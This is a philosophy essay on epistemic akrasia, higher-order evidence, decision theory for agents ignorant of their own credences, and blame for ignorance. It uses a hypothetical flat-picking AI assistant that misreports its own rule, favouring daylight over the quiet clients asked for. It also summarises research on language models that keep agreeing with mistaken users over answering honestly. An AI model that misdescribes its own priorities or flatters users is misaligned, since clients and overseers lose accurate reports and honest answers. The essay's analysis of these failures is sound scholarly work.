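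Titelbaum and Littlejohn give up the third claim, so for them Jane was already irrational when she accepted the lesson. Others give up the second, so that Jane can rationally follow the correct rule of logic while believing it is incorrect. Giving up the first would mean that even "do not believe contradictions" no longer applied to everyone. Another option is to keep all three and accept that rationality sometimes has requirements that nobody can meet together.

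Field thinks that denying the third claim fails as a solution, although it seems to require giving up the least, because nobody has adequately explained why rationality is the one subject on which reasonable mistakes are impossible. Titelbaum's explanation is that everyone has a priori justification for believing the truth about what rationality requires, and that no experience can outweigh it. Field replies that most recent defenders of a priori justification think contrary evidence can defeat it. Truths about what rationality requires might be immune to such evidence if they were all as obvious as basic logic, but many depend on the details of an agent's situation and are not obvious.

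Littlejohn's explanation is that rationality is competence in handling reasons, and a false belief about what reasons require is a sign of incompetence. Field asks what this competence involves. If it involves having true beliefs about rationality, then people who reason perfectly but have never thought about the subject are incompetent. If it involves only avoiding false beliefs, it is unclear why someone who reasons just as well despite a false theory is any less competent. Skilled performers often have false beliefs about how they do what they do.

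These objections do not refute Titelbaum's derivation, since they attack his explanation of the conclusion and not the steps that lead to it. But as Field points out, someone who finds the conclusion incredible can treat that as a reason to reject the premise that akrasia is always irrational. The question is then whether that premise is true.

### Three answers to evidence against one's own reasoning

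Most cases that test the ban involve higher-order evidence, evidence about whether one's own reasoning or judgement is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses the example of Aisha, who is flying a small plane and calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She is right, and her evidence strongly supports her conclusion. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

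One answer is that her belief loses its support and she should become much less confident that she has enough fuel. This fits the thought that heading out over the Pacific would be reckless. But her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and the gauge readings haven't changed. If those readings and her other information entail that she has enough fuel, then on this answer she should not believe something that her evidence guarantees.

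This answer also seems to conflict with the Fixed Point Thesis, because Aisha may come to believe, falsely, that her original conclusion was never rational. Skipper argues in *Reconciling Enkrasia and Higher-Order Defeat* that the answer is still compatible with the ban on akrasia. In his example, Mary rationally believes that her son Peter is a brilliant pianist, then reads a study showing that most parents overestimate their children. Her assessment was unbiased, but she gives it up and concludes that it was irrational all along. She isn't akratic, because she is mistaken only about her earlier situation; in her present one, the study has made the old belief irrational. Skipper thus accepts Titelbaum's result about one's current situation but rejects its extension to other situations. This is more principled than Titelbaum allows, because it makes no exception for particular falsehoods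 about rationality. The evidence that makes it rational to believe the falsehood also changes the person's situation, so she is no longer in the one the falsehood is about.

On the second answer, Aisha should keep her conclusion and reject the suggestion that it was irrational. Titelbaum is committed to something like this, and he tests it on a harder case. Greg does a sum correctly, and then a thousand mathematicians, all better at arithmetic than he is, tell him that his answer is wrong. Titelbaum holds that Greg would be making a mistake of rationality if he gave up his answer, and admits that this "feels preposterous". As a fallback, he suggests that Greg may have no flawless option, because ignoring the experts and believing them about his sum are both faults.

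The third answer is that both attitudes can be rational together. Aisha should believe that she has enough fuel, because her instruments support that. She should also believe that her evidence probably doesn't support it, because of what she knows about pilots at her altitude. Holding both beliefs makes her akratic. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz objects that if this were rational once, it would be rational on every flight. Aisha could then count each of her conclusions as correct and infer from her perfect record that hypoxia doesn't affect her, which is absurd.

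But akrasia doesn't always look absurd. Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia*, compares two people. Anya is a doctor who has been awake for 30 hours and has often miscalculated doses when tired. If she remains confident of a dose while conceding that her confidence is probably irrational, she is being unreasonable. Chitra is a student whose professors have convinced her that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. The professors agree that beliefs based on past experience are usually true, but deny that such beliefs are rational. Chitra is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as sandwiches always have, though she thinks that her confidence is irrational. It would be odd to tell her to worry about the sandwich. Anya's reason for doubting her rationality is also a reason to think that she has got the dose wrong, while Chitra's is no reason to think that the sandwich is poisonous.

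The first answer can therefore be right for Anya and Aisha while the third is right for Chitra. This is a serious problem for the derivation, which works only if akrasia is always irrational. Titelbaum could reply that Chitra was irrational to believe her professors. But they are experts and she has no sign that their view is unusual, so the reply depends on the indefeasible justification that Field found unexplained.

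### Weatherson's place in the dispute

Weatherson reaches the third answer through normative externalism, the view that people should live up to the correct principles whether or not they accept them. In epistemology, he holds that a rational person has to change their confidence in a claim only when they get new evidence about that claim, and that evidence about their own reasoning doesn't count. His example of a rational akratic is Aki, who has accepted a mistaken argument that nobody should believe anything on testimony, but still believes a friend who tells her that the Detroit Tigers won last night. Weatherson calls her "a paragon of rationality" because she believes what the evidence supports.

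Weatherson's case for the view rests partly on the trouble with its rivals. On one rival view, following one's own principles matters most, but fanatics do well by that standard. On a more moderate view, what matters is following principles that it is rational to accept. Weatherson asks what "rational" means here, using an invented character, Antoine, who thinks he should kill a prankster to stop more pranks. If it means fitting with the rest of Antoine's beliefs, his principles may count as rational. If it means supported by the evidence, the moderate view relies on an external standard. Russell thinks this leaves out a middle position, on which rationality depends on whether Antoine weighed his evidence as well as he could before reaching his conclusion.

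Russell's main objection is a case in which Milica's reliable friend Danail tells her that he saw a mutual friend at the mall, and she believes him. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at processing testimony. Weatherson maintains that she should remain just as confident, because taking the drug is not evidence that the friend was elsewhere or that Danail is unreliable. Russell answers that it has the same effect as evidence against Danail. In both cases she has reason to distrust her belief, whether the fault lies in what she was told or in how she processed it. Weatherson himself accepts that a single counterexample would refute his principle.

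Weatherson argues that his critics must also accept the principle that a person who has made a judgement must set aside the evidence behind it and consider only how reliable the judgement is. He shows that this principle can lead to an endless regress, or to absurdities such as expecting a team to win more games than it plays. Russell responds that critics can let the drug count against Milica's belief without adopting any such general principle, and nothing in the example seems to require it.

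Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a better defence of Weatherson. She distinguishes assessing a belief from assessing the disposition behind it. Milica's belief fits her evidence, but someone disposed to ignore warnings of this kind will usually be ignoring accurate ones. The disposition is bad even though it does no harm here, and that could be why she seems unreasonable. This explains the intuition without giving up the principle, but it creates a problem for Weatherson, who says that thinking one's own belief irrational is no mark against either the belief or the believer. If the bad disposition allows Milica to keep a belief that she now has reason to consider irrational, there is something wrong with her as a believer.

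Russell also complains that normative externalism gives no guidance. In one example, pranksters threaten to prank a hundred people unless Zania pranks Vicky. Weatherson advises her to do it if consequentialism is true and to refuse if a theory that forbids it is true, but Zania doesn't know which theory is true. Russell wonders, though, whether his own suggestion, that she should do the best she can, would help her any more.

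### Two mistakes by the flat-picking assistant

"I put quiet first" is the assistant's false belief about itself, and no amount of reflection on rationality would correct it. Titelbaum explicitly exempts mistakes about the contents of one's own state from the Fixed Point Thesis, so the thesis does not make this belief irrational.

Titelbaum also sets aside cases like the assistant's, where an agent seems to violate the ban on akrasia without knowing it. The assistant gives daylight more weight while believing that it shouldn't, but it doesn't know that it does this. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, give an example that shows why such cases are set aside. An oracle tells you that if you believe a certain claim, rationality requires you to believe it, and if you don't, rationality forbids it. You think that you believe the claim, so you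 conclude that rationality requires you to. In fact, you don't believe it. You are akratic because you lack a belief that you think rationality requires, but you haven't gone against your own judgement in any way that you could notice.

The belief "My actual rule is the rational one for these clients" sounds more like a mistake about rationality, but whether it is one depends on why the assistant holds it. If the assistant thinks its actual rule puts quiet first, it is right about what would be rational and wrong only about which rule it follows. In that case, "my actual rule" works like "what Frank wrote on the napkin", and the thesis doesn't apply.

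Suppose the assistant has seen its log and knows that it puts daylight first, but still calls this rule rational. It may have read a misleading survey reporting that people who ask for quiet are happier in bright flats. Then it is wrong about people, and its rule may be rational given what it has read. But suppose it has no such evidence, intends to give clients the quiet they asked for, and knows that the bright flat over the bus stop won't do that. If it still thinks that recommending this flat is a rational way to carry out its intention, it is wrong about how means relate to ends. That is an a priori mistake about rationality, and by the Fixed Point Thesis the mistake is irrational.

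Philosophers would disagree most about an assistant that made this last mistake because a trusted expert on rationality had taught it to. For Titelbaum, the teaching makes no difference. Someone who accepts Christensen's verdict on Chitra could say that the teaching makes the assistant's belief about its rule rational but leaves its recommendations irrational. On a third view, which Titelbaum rejects, the right teaching could make even the recommendations rational.

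If the assistant says only that clients ought to have daylight regardless of what they ask for, its mistake is moral, and Titelbaum's thesis, as he states it, doesn't cover moral mistakes. He thinks his argument would extend to any standard that has its own version of the Akratic Principle, but he doubts every standard does. For example, a man who is about to drink petrol he takes for gin has, on one view of reasons, a strong reason not to drink it and no reason to believe he shouldn't.

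A judge can find out which mistake the assistant is making by describing an unnamed agent with the same aim, clients and information about the flats, and asking the assistant which recommendation would be rational for that agent. If the assistant chooses the quiet flat, it probably understands what rationality requires and is wrong only about itself.

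## Judging decisions and learning by an agent that is wrong about its own rule

An agent that is wrong only about itself still has to make choices. The standard theory of rational choice judges them using the agent's credences (degrees of belief, from 0 to 1), its utilities (numbers for how much it wants each outcome) and the acts open to it. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. The theory doesn't require the agent to know its own credences or utilities, and if Williamson is right about luminosity, it often won't know them. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2023), show that such an agent can follow the theory perfectly and still take bets that it cannot win.

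### Jane's bet

Jane has credence 1/2 that it will rain. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if it stays dry and costs her $1 if it rains. The bet's expected value, given her credence, is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or 50 cents, so she takes it. If it rains, she was unlucky, because someone with exactly her beliefs, desires and options could have won.

Now suppose that Jane is only 50% sure that her credence in rain is 1/2. A new bet pays $2 if her credence is anything other than 1/2 and costs $1 if it is 1/2. Like the earlier bet, this one looks worth 50 cents to her. But her credence is 1/2, so she loses, and this time the loss isn't bad luck, because the bet is about her credences and anyone who shared them would lose.

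Isaacs and Levinstein think that a rational choice can turn out badly but cannot be bound to. Their remedy is to calculate expected utility conditional on the agent's decision situation, meaning its actual credences, utilities and available acts:

value of an act = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | actual decision situation) × utility(outcome)

If the weather has nothing to do with Jane's state of mind, conditioning on her actual credences leaves the rain bet worth +50 cents. But it also assigns probability 1 to her credence in rain being 1/2, so the bet about her credence is worth −$1 and she should decline it.

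This norm uses a fact that Jane doesn't know, her actual credence in rain, but so does ordinary decision theory. Any rule that turns credences and utilities into acts takes that credence as an input, whether or not she knows what it is. Isaacs and Levinstein also use her credence to rule out possibilities. They imagine someone building a robot, Hal, who will never be certain of his own credences. The builder can't change that but can choose how Hal's credences produce his acts, and Hal will win more bets if the builder chooses the conditional calculation.

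Jane herself has reason to prefer the conditional rule to the standard one. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence is 1/2, in which case the conditional rule would have her decline the bet and get nothing, and a 50% chance that it isn't, in which case the rule would have her take the bet and win $2. So she expects to win $1 with the conditional rule and 50 cents with the standard one. This is an instance of a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which holds when the agent's acts neither affect nor give evidence about the facts at stake.

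The standard rule also lets a bookmaker profit from Jane without knowing her credence. Suppose her credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks these equally likely. The bookmaker offers two tickets at 25 cents each. Ticket A pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4. Ticket B pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6. If her credence is 0.6, she values ticket A at 30 cents and ticket B at 20 cents, so she buys only A, which cannot pay. If her credence is 0.4, the values are reversed, so she buys only B, which cannot pay either. She loses 25 cents whatever her credence or the weather.

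### A standard for choices and a procedure for making them

The conditional rule can be very hard to follow. An agent who obeyed it would bet her life for a nickel that her decision situation is what it actually is, even if she thought this unlikely and expected to die. She could not explain why she was making the bet. The rule therefore seems to fail Frank Jackson's test that a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind.

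Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard decision theory fails Jackson's test too. Someone who is confident of rain, but has no idea how confident, cannot tell whether an even-odds bet on rain maximises her expected utility. People can also be wrong about which acts are available to them. John sees $100 on the pavement and bends down to get it, but his back gives out and he ends up in hospital. He thought he could pick up the money, but he couldn't, and the theory ranks only available acts.

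Sometimes the conditional rule is easier to follow. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is fairly sure he isn't one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press the button, and he doesn't know whether he really wants psychopaths dead. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would bring about, so on the standard version the right choice depends on what Paul wants, and he can't work it out. On the conditional version, he can work out that he shouldn't press the button in either case. If he wants psychopaths dead, that desire makes it likely that he is one, so pressing would probably kill him. If he doesn't, he has no reason to press.

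A more serious objection than the one about guidance is that the theory seems arbitrary about which facts it uses. If it can use facts about Jane that she doesn't know, why not her height or tomorrow's weather? Isaacs and Levinstein answer that decision theory already uses credences, utilities and options but not heights, and they would accept a height-sensitive rule for an agent that someone could build to respond to its height. That is a good answer for Hal's builder, but it doesn't show that Jane reasoned badly, since she handled both bets equally well with the information she had.

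The objection is much weaker if the conditional calculation is used only to judge choices and designs, not to make choices, because the agent then doesn't need to be able to carry it out. By the conditional standard, Jane's second bet was a bad choice. A sensible procedure for her might be to refuse bets about her own mind unless she has some independent check on it, and to consider why someone is offering them.

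Suppose the flat-picking assistant can either choose a flat for a client or pass the client to a human agent. Passing the client on is worth 0, a choice that puts quiet first is worth 10, and a choice that puts daylight first is worth −20. The assistant is 90% sure that it puts quiet first, so keeping the client looks worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But it actually puts daylight first, so keeping the client is worth −20. Isaacs and Levinstein's facts to hold fixed include how an agent turns credences and utilities into acts, so by the conditional standard the assistant should have passed the client on. The developer could apply this standard by measuring how the assistant weighs quiet against daylight and rerouting these clients. The assistant could only follow a cruder procedure, such as passing on any client whose request it has no test results for.

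The conditional standard takes an agent's ultimate goals as given, so it can't be used to criticise them. If the assistant's preference for daylight is a faulty way of trying to satisfy the client, the preference is a mistake by this standard. If the assistant ultimately wants daylight, choosing the bright flat above the bus stop is right by this standard and wrong only by the clients' norm.

### When an act is evidence about the agent

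An agent that can't inspect its own procedure can still learn about it from its own actions, and this can distort its choices. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with robots that cannot read their own source code. Half of them enjoy smoking, which is worth +10 to them. For the rest it is a small expense, worth −1. A hunter has a list of the robots that enjoy smoking and will destroy each of them, whether or not it smokes. Being destroyed is worth −100 to any robot. The robots know all this, but not which kind they are. Each robot uses its utilities in its calculations, but the part of it that forms beliefs has no access to them.

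Evidential decision theory rates an act by the outcomes the agent should expect if it performs the act, even if the act doesn't cause them. If smoke-lovers always smoked and the others never did, smoking would prove that the hunter was coming, so a smoke-lover that followed this theory would refrain. But if robots smoked only by accident, smoking wouldn't be evidence that the hunter was coming, and smoke-lovers would start. So they choose to smoke only some of the time. When half the robots are smoke-lovers, a formula in the comments implies that smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others do by accident. A robot that smokes is then 60% likely to be on the list, compared with about 50% for one that doesn't. The extra ten percentage points of risk lower its expected utility by 10, which exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking.

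The smoke-lovers have given up nearly all their smoking and gained nothing, because the hunter is coming anyway. A robot that knew its own tastes would not have this problem, since it would learn nothing new about itself by smoking. Causal decision theory also handles this case correctly, because smoking doesn't cause the hunter to come.

But one commenter changed the payoffs so that causal decision theory fails. In this version, smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover if the hunter is coming and −90 if not, while refraining is worth 0 either way. A smoke-lover that thinks it has a 50% chance of being on the list calculates the expected value of smoking as 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 and refrains. Yet it is on the list, so smoking would have gained it 10. Isaacs and Levinstein's calculation gives the better answer in both versions, because a smoke-lover's actual utilities guarantee that the hunter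 is coming.

Another commenter defended the robot that refrained, comparing it to someone deciding whether to pick up a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones, in a country where most people are evil. A person who can't tell which kind they are would be wise to leave the sword alone. Both commenters can be right, since the first judges the choice by the facts about the agent and the second by what the agent could know.

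### Learning that leaves the error in place

*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2024) describes an economic model in which an agent keeps learning carefully from its own acts but never works out its rule. The agent is wrong about its own motives and takes its view of them for granted. It remembers its acts but not what prompted them, so it infers its reasons from the acts.

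One of their illustrations is a student who goes to too many parties. Suppose the hours he spends at parties each week equal the fun he expects minus the future cost as he weighs it. The fun he expects is the average of his long-run estimate of how much fun parties are and his impression of this week's. The true average fun is 10, and the future cost is also 10. He gives that cost 60% of its proper weight but is sure that he gives it 80%.

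| | His estimate of parties | Hours he predicts | Hours he spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| In the long run | 14 | 14 − 8 = 6 | 12 − 6 = 6 |

At first he spends four hours a week at parties instead of the two he predicted. Since he is sure that he subtracted 8 for the future, he concludes that he must have been expecting 12 units of fun. His long-run estimate was only 10, so his weekly impressions must have averaged 14. They really averaged 10, but he has forgotten them. He therefore raises his estimate of parties, which makes him stay longer, and he settles at 14. The general formula is:

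final estimate = true value + (believed weight − actual weight) × future cost / (1 − share of the long-run estimate)

Here that is 10 + 0.2 × 10 / 0.5 = 14. He now predicts his behaviour perfectly and has no reason to change his mind. But he spends two more hours at parties than an equally impatient student who knows how impatient he is.

The error shows only when his incentives change, so a judge who tested his self-knowledge by asking him to predict an ordinary week would find his prediction correct. If the future cost rises to 15, he predicts that he will cut back to 14 − 12 = 2 hours, but he actually cuts back to 12 − 9 = 3.

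Heidhues and colleagues find signs of this pattern in a 2022 study of payday-loan borrowers by Allcott and colleagues. Inexperienced borrowers gave the future a measured weight of 0.73 but believed they gave it 0.92. For experienced borrowers, both figures were 0.86. If borrowers had learned the truth about themselves, their beliefs should have fallen to about 0.73. Instead, experienced borrowers' measured weight was closer to what inexperienced borrowers believed. Experienced borrowers also still overestimated how much a reward for borrowing less would affect them. Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers had always understood their own impatience and learned only how costly repayment was, but that doesn't explain the overestimate.

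The student updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and starts with correct expectations about parties, but he mistakenly gives no probability to the truth about his own motives. Isaacs and Levinstein's remedy can't help him, because it requires an agent to give its actual situation some probability. Heidhues and colleagues admit that real people revise their views of themselves, though slowly, and treat the fixed belief as a simplification.

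The flat-picking assistant could make the same mistake if someone gave it a log of its recommendations without the noise readings. It would see that it had recommended the flat above the bus stop and, if it were certain that it put quiet first, infer that the flat must have been quiet. After enough such cases, it might conclude that bus stops make little noise. So a log helps an assistant only if it is willing to doubt its stated rule.

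An agent can also know which policy it follows but be wrong about whether that policy is good. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Suppose that users approve of 60% of the agreeable answers and 80% of the honest ones, but the model assumes that the two approval rates must add up to 100%. If it always agrees, it observes 60% approval and infers that honest answers would get only 40%, so it keeps agreeing.

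Occasional honest answers don't correct the model's preference for agreement. If it answers honestly 20% of the time, the value of θ that best fits its experience is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.52, which still favours agreement, even though its own records show that users like the honest answers better. Its estimate favours honesty only if it answers honestly more than 25% of the time. A model that starts out honest stays honest, because it sees 80% approval and infers that agreement would get 20%. If users disliked both kinds of answer more often than not, the model would keep switching between them, because disapproval of one would raise its estimate of approval for the other.

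More data of the same kind won't correct the model, because its assumption can't represent a world in which users like both kinds of answer. Xu and colleagues say their experiments on six families of language models matched the theory's predictions. But the trap depends on this assumption. A model that estimated the two approval rates separately would soon learn that honesty does better, if it tried both kinds of answer.

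### The decision theories that models profess

A judge can ask a language model which decision theory it accepts, then compare its choices with that theory. A common test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theory favours taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is already inside.

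In early 2026, a LessWrong post titled *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reported that seven leading models all took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Most also said they would smoke if a gene caused both smoking and cancer, though simple versions of evidential decision theory advise against smoking in that case. Together, these answers fit functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The models could also have picked up these answers from online discussions of the problems.

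The post tested whether the models were answering from principle by reducing the $1 million in the closed box to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and the post treats switching as a sign that a model was not reasoning from principle. But evidential decision theory recommends switching here. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the closed box alone is worth 0.99 × 1,001, or about $991, while both boxes are worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001, or about $1,010. Grok and DeepSeek both did this calculation, but only DeepSeek's answer followed from it, since Grok still took one box.

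In August 2026, researchers showed that training can change the theory a model professes. They trained Kimi K2.6 on versions of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The training compared each answer with others from the same batch. In a batch where 90% of answers cooperated, cooperating answers averaged 0.8 points and defecting ones 1.8, so the training reinforced defection even though the copies would do better if they all cooperated.

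After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, it said yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none. Its choices and its professed theory changed together, so they were connected in some way. But the training also reinforced the written arguments that led to defection, and Kimi may simply have learned to repeat them when asked about decision theory.

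A model's behaviour in one problem may not match its stated view on another. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a twin less readily than they took one box, though the two problems have much the same structure. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested behaviour more systematically by telling nine models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them, from 0% to 100%, and sampling ten choices at each level. Six models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and stopped cooperating as similarity rose further, which fits neither causal nor evidential decision theory.

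A model that cooperates at high similarity may be following evidential decision theory, or it might just cooperate whenever the similarity score looks large. A judge can distinguish these rules by changing the payoffs. In the Kimi experiment, if b is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating is worth b − (1 − b) and defecting is worth 2(1 − b), so an evidential reasoner should switch to cooperation when b passes 75%. If the loss from being the only cooperator rises from 1 to 4, the switch should move to about 86%. A model that cooperates whenever the similarity score is above 75% would still switch at 75%, and a causal reasoner would always defect.

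The judge also has to find out what the model assumes about a player who doesn't match its choice. Kundu and colleagues found that models most often assume such a player will defect. Under that assumption, defecting is worth 0, and the switch should move from 50% to 80%. They report that models' choices shifted with the payoffs roughly as a formula of this kind predicts, and followed it more closely when the models reasoned for longer. This is better evidence of a rule than anything the models say about Newcomb's problem. But three of the nine models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable, which gave them no evidence that the other player was like them.

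To show that a model actually follows the decision theory it professes, a judge would need to predict from the theory, before seeing the model's choices, where those choices will switch, then test the predictions on problems that don't resemble the famous ones. The problems should include cases like the smoking gene, where evidential and functional decision theory can recommend different choices. The model's choices should also have consequences, as when it sets prices or places bids, because its answer to a hypothetical question may be only another self-report.

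## Separating the error from blame

An agent can misdescribe its rule, break its clients' norm and choose badly as a result, and still not be to blame. Most work on blame and ignorance concerns people, so the example here is a person who makes the assistant's mistake. Dana, a letting agent, sincerely believes that she puts quiet first for clients who ask for it, but her recommendations give more weight to daylight. Her firm logs every recommendation, and she has never opened the log. One client, a nurse who works nights, ends up in a bright flat above a bus stop.

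### When ignorance excuses

Most philosophers accept that innocent ignorance of the facts excuses wrongdoing, as Srinivasan assumed in Fred's case, but they disagree about when ignorance is innocent. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman give the most forgiving answer. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs their answer as a regress.

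Dana didn't know that she favoured daylight, so she is to blame for the nurse's flat only if she is to blame for not knowing. People can't choose their beliefs at will, so she can be to blame for her ignorance only through something she did or failed to do earlier, such as leaving the log unread. Philosophers call this earlier failure a "benighting act", and they call following blame back to it "tracing". The same condition applies to the benighting act. If it never occurred to Dana that she ought to read the log, she was ignorant then too, and we have to look further back, perhaps to when she skipped a training session on checking one's record. She is to blame only if we eventually find something she did while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered.

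Zimmerman thinks that ignorance very rarely starts with an act that defies the agent's own judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosen worries that nobody can reliably identify such an act, because a person who defies her own judgement looks much like a person who talks herself out of it first. Both apply the argument to moral as well as factual ignorance, so a great many wrongdoers turn out to be blameless.

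Some critics agree that blame requires awareness but think less awareness is enough. Alexander Guerrero holds that someone who realises her action might well be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if she never concludes that it is wrong. Dana might then be to blame if she once wondered whether her recommendations matched her sales talk and let the thought go.

Elizabeth Harman and Weatherson reject the argument as applied to moral ignorance. They think blame depends on whether an act shows a lack of concern for other people's interests. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for the slave whatever he believes about slavery, so his moral ignorance is no excuse. Factual ignorance usually still excuses on this view, because an agent can't show indifference to a harm she has no idea she is causing. Dana is therefore probably blameless, unless her failure to check shows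 that she never cared much whether her clients slept.

Suppose instead that Dana knows she puts daylight first and thinks that clients' wishes don't matter. Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse her if she is not to blame for holding this view, but Harman and Weatherson would not. Rosen thinks it unfair to blame someone who blamelessly sees no compelling moral reason to act differently. Matthew Talbert, who sides with Harman, sees nothing unfair in blaming people who knowingly and deliberately harm others, even if nobody could reasonably have expected them to know better. The two sides partly mean different things by blame. Talbert asks what an act reveals about the person who did it, while Rosen asks whether that person deserves to suffer for it.

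A third group, the capacitarians, asks whether the agent should and could have known. In George Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there distracts her for several hours, and she returns to find the dog unconscious. She bore the dog no ill will and made no earlier decision that was obviously wrong, but she still seems blameworthy. Capacitarians say this is because she was able to remember, nothing serious prevented her, and the dog's safety depended on it. Dana is to blame by the same test, since she could have read the log at any time and her clients were relying on her.

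The usual objection is that people don't remember or notice things at will. Sher accepts this and gives up the requirement that people control what they are to blame for, while other capacitarians argue that people do have enough control over what they notice. Talbert and Neil Levy suspect that the story misleads people, who wrongly infer from the dog's suffering that Alessandra didn't care. Murray and colleagues found evidence against this in 2019. People's judgements in forgetting cases mainly followed whether the person who forgot had an adequate opportunity to remember.

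If Dana had no log and no other way to discover her preference, all of these theories would excuse her. Rosen and Zimmerman would find no benighting act, Harman and Weatherson would find no lack of concern, and the capacitarians would find nothing she could have known. They would also excuse the flat-picking assistant if its error was only contained, assuming blame applies to software at all. The choice between these theories matters more for an agent that could have tested itself, or for one that knows its rule and sees nothing wrong with it.

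### Blaming someone for a belief

The nurse might resent Dana for the flat. It is less clear that anyone could blame Dana just for believing something false about herself. Boult, in *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame*, gives the example of Bob, who believes without justification that there are 799 motes of dust on his desk. Bob is being unreasonable, but it would be absurd to resent him for it.

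Boult thinks that people nevertheless have a way of blaming each other for beliefs. By default, they intend to take one another's word and expect one another to form beliefs with reasonable care. Boult calls these intentions and expectations an epistemic relationship. To blame someone epistemically is to judge that they have fallen short of the relationship's standards and to change one's own intentions and expectations in response, usually by trusting them less on that subject. Dana's colleagues might stop believing what she says about her own habits and stop inviting her to help review the firm's advice, while still taking her word about rents.

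The philosopher Tim Smartt objects to the view that losing trust in someone is a way of blaming them, because people also lose trust in those they excuse. Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, repeats an example from Daniel Greco about someone whose mother has sent money to a fake Nigerian prince. The child will be slower to believe her next investment tip, but won't blame her, because she is senile.

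In his reply, *Epistemic Blame as Relationship Modification*, Boult says that a loss of trust is blame only when it reflects a judgement that the person has failed to meet legitimate expectations. People legitimately expect each other to avoid bad reasoning unless they have an excuse. The mother has an excuse, so the child's caution is prudence rather than blame.

Piovarchy argues in *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification* that this creates two new problems. If a good excuse means that no expectation was violated, a person whose bad beliefs come from growing up in a cult has met expectations as fully as a person whose beliefs are justified. Boult also now needs a separate theory of when people are excused, which would leave relationships with little to explain. Boult could answer the first point by saying that the cult member breaks a norm of belief without letting anyone down as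 a fellow inquirer. The second is harder to answer. In T. M. Scanlon's account of moral blame, on which Boult models his own, an excuse shows that an act didn't reflect a bad attitude. A friend who doesn't help you move house because he is in a coma hasn't shown that he doesn't care. But people who care about the truth and try hard to find it can still reason foolishly, and sometimes they are to blame for it, so their attitudes don't separate the blameworthy from the excused.

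Heil concludes that losing trust is not a form of blame. Criminal law distinguishes punishments, which require guilt, from preventive measures, which don't. A German court can commit a man to a psychiatric hospital because his hallucinations make him dangerous, without holding him culpable for an assault. Losing trust is similarly a way to stop an unreliable source from misleading people, and it can occur with or without blame. The flat-picking assistant's clients should stop relying on what it says about its own priorities, and they can do so without deciding whether it is to blame.

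### Excuses and other ways of being blameless

Without a log, Dana is blameless for a recommendation that broke the norm, and externalists would say that she has an excuse. In *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, Littlejohn defends this description of blameless false beliefs with J. L. Austin's distinction between two kinds of defence. To justify an act is to show that the person had sufficient reason for it, and to excuse it is to concede that they didn't but show that blame would still be inappropriate. If these are the only defences, every unjustified but blameless error is excused.

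Some internalists, like Wedgwood, object to grouping careful believers with insane killers. Littlejohn also has a reply to them, which is that excuses have little in common anyway. Austin's examples include accidents, slips, nudges and misunderstandings, so a defence isn't shown to be a justification just because it works differently from another. This blocks the internalists' argument, but it makes "excused" mean little more than "unjustified and not to blame".

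Brown (2017), in *Blame and Wrongdoing*, looks for a single condition that explains why people are sometimes blameless for breaking norms of action and norms of belief. Brown sets aside cases in which a more important norm takes priority, as when a guest leaves the table early to save the Queen from terrorists. Believing that one is complying with the norm is not enough to make one blameless. A teacher who refuses to believe an ingredients list and gives peanuts to an allergic child is to blame, even if the refusal is sincere. Lacking the belief that one is breaking the norm is not enough either, since a teacher who thinks there is a 50% chance that a dish contains peanuts should not serve it to the child.

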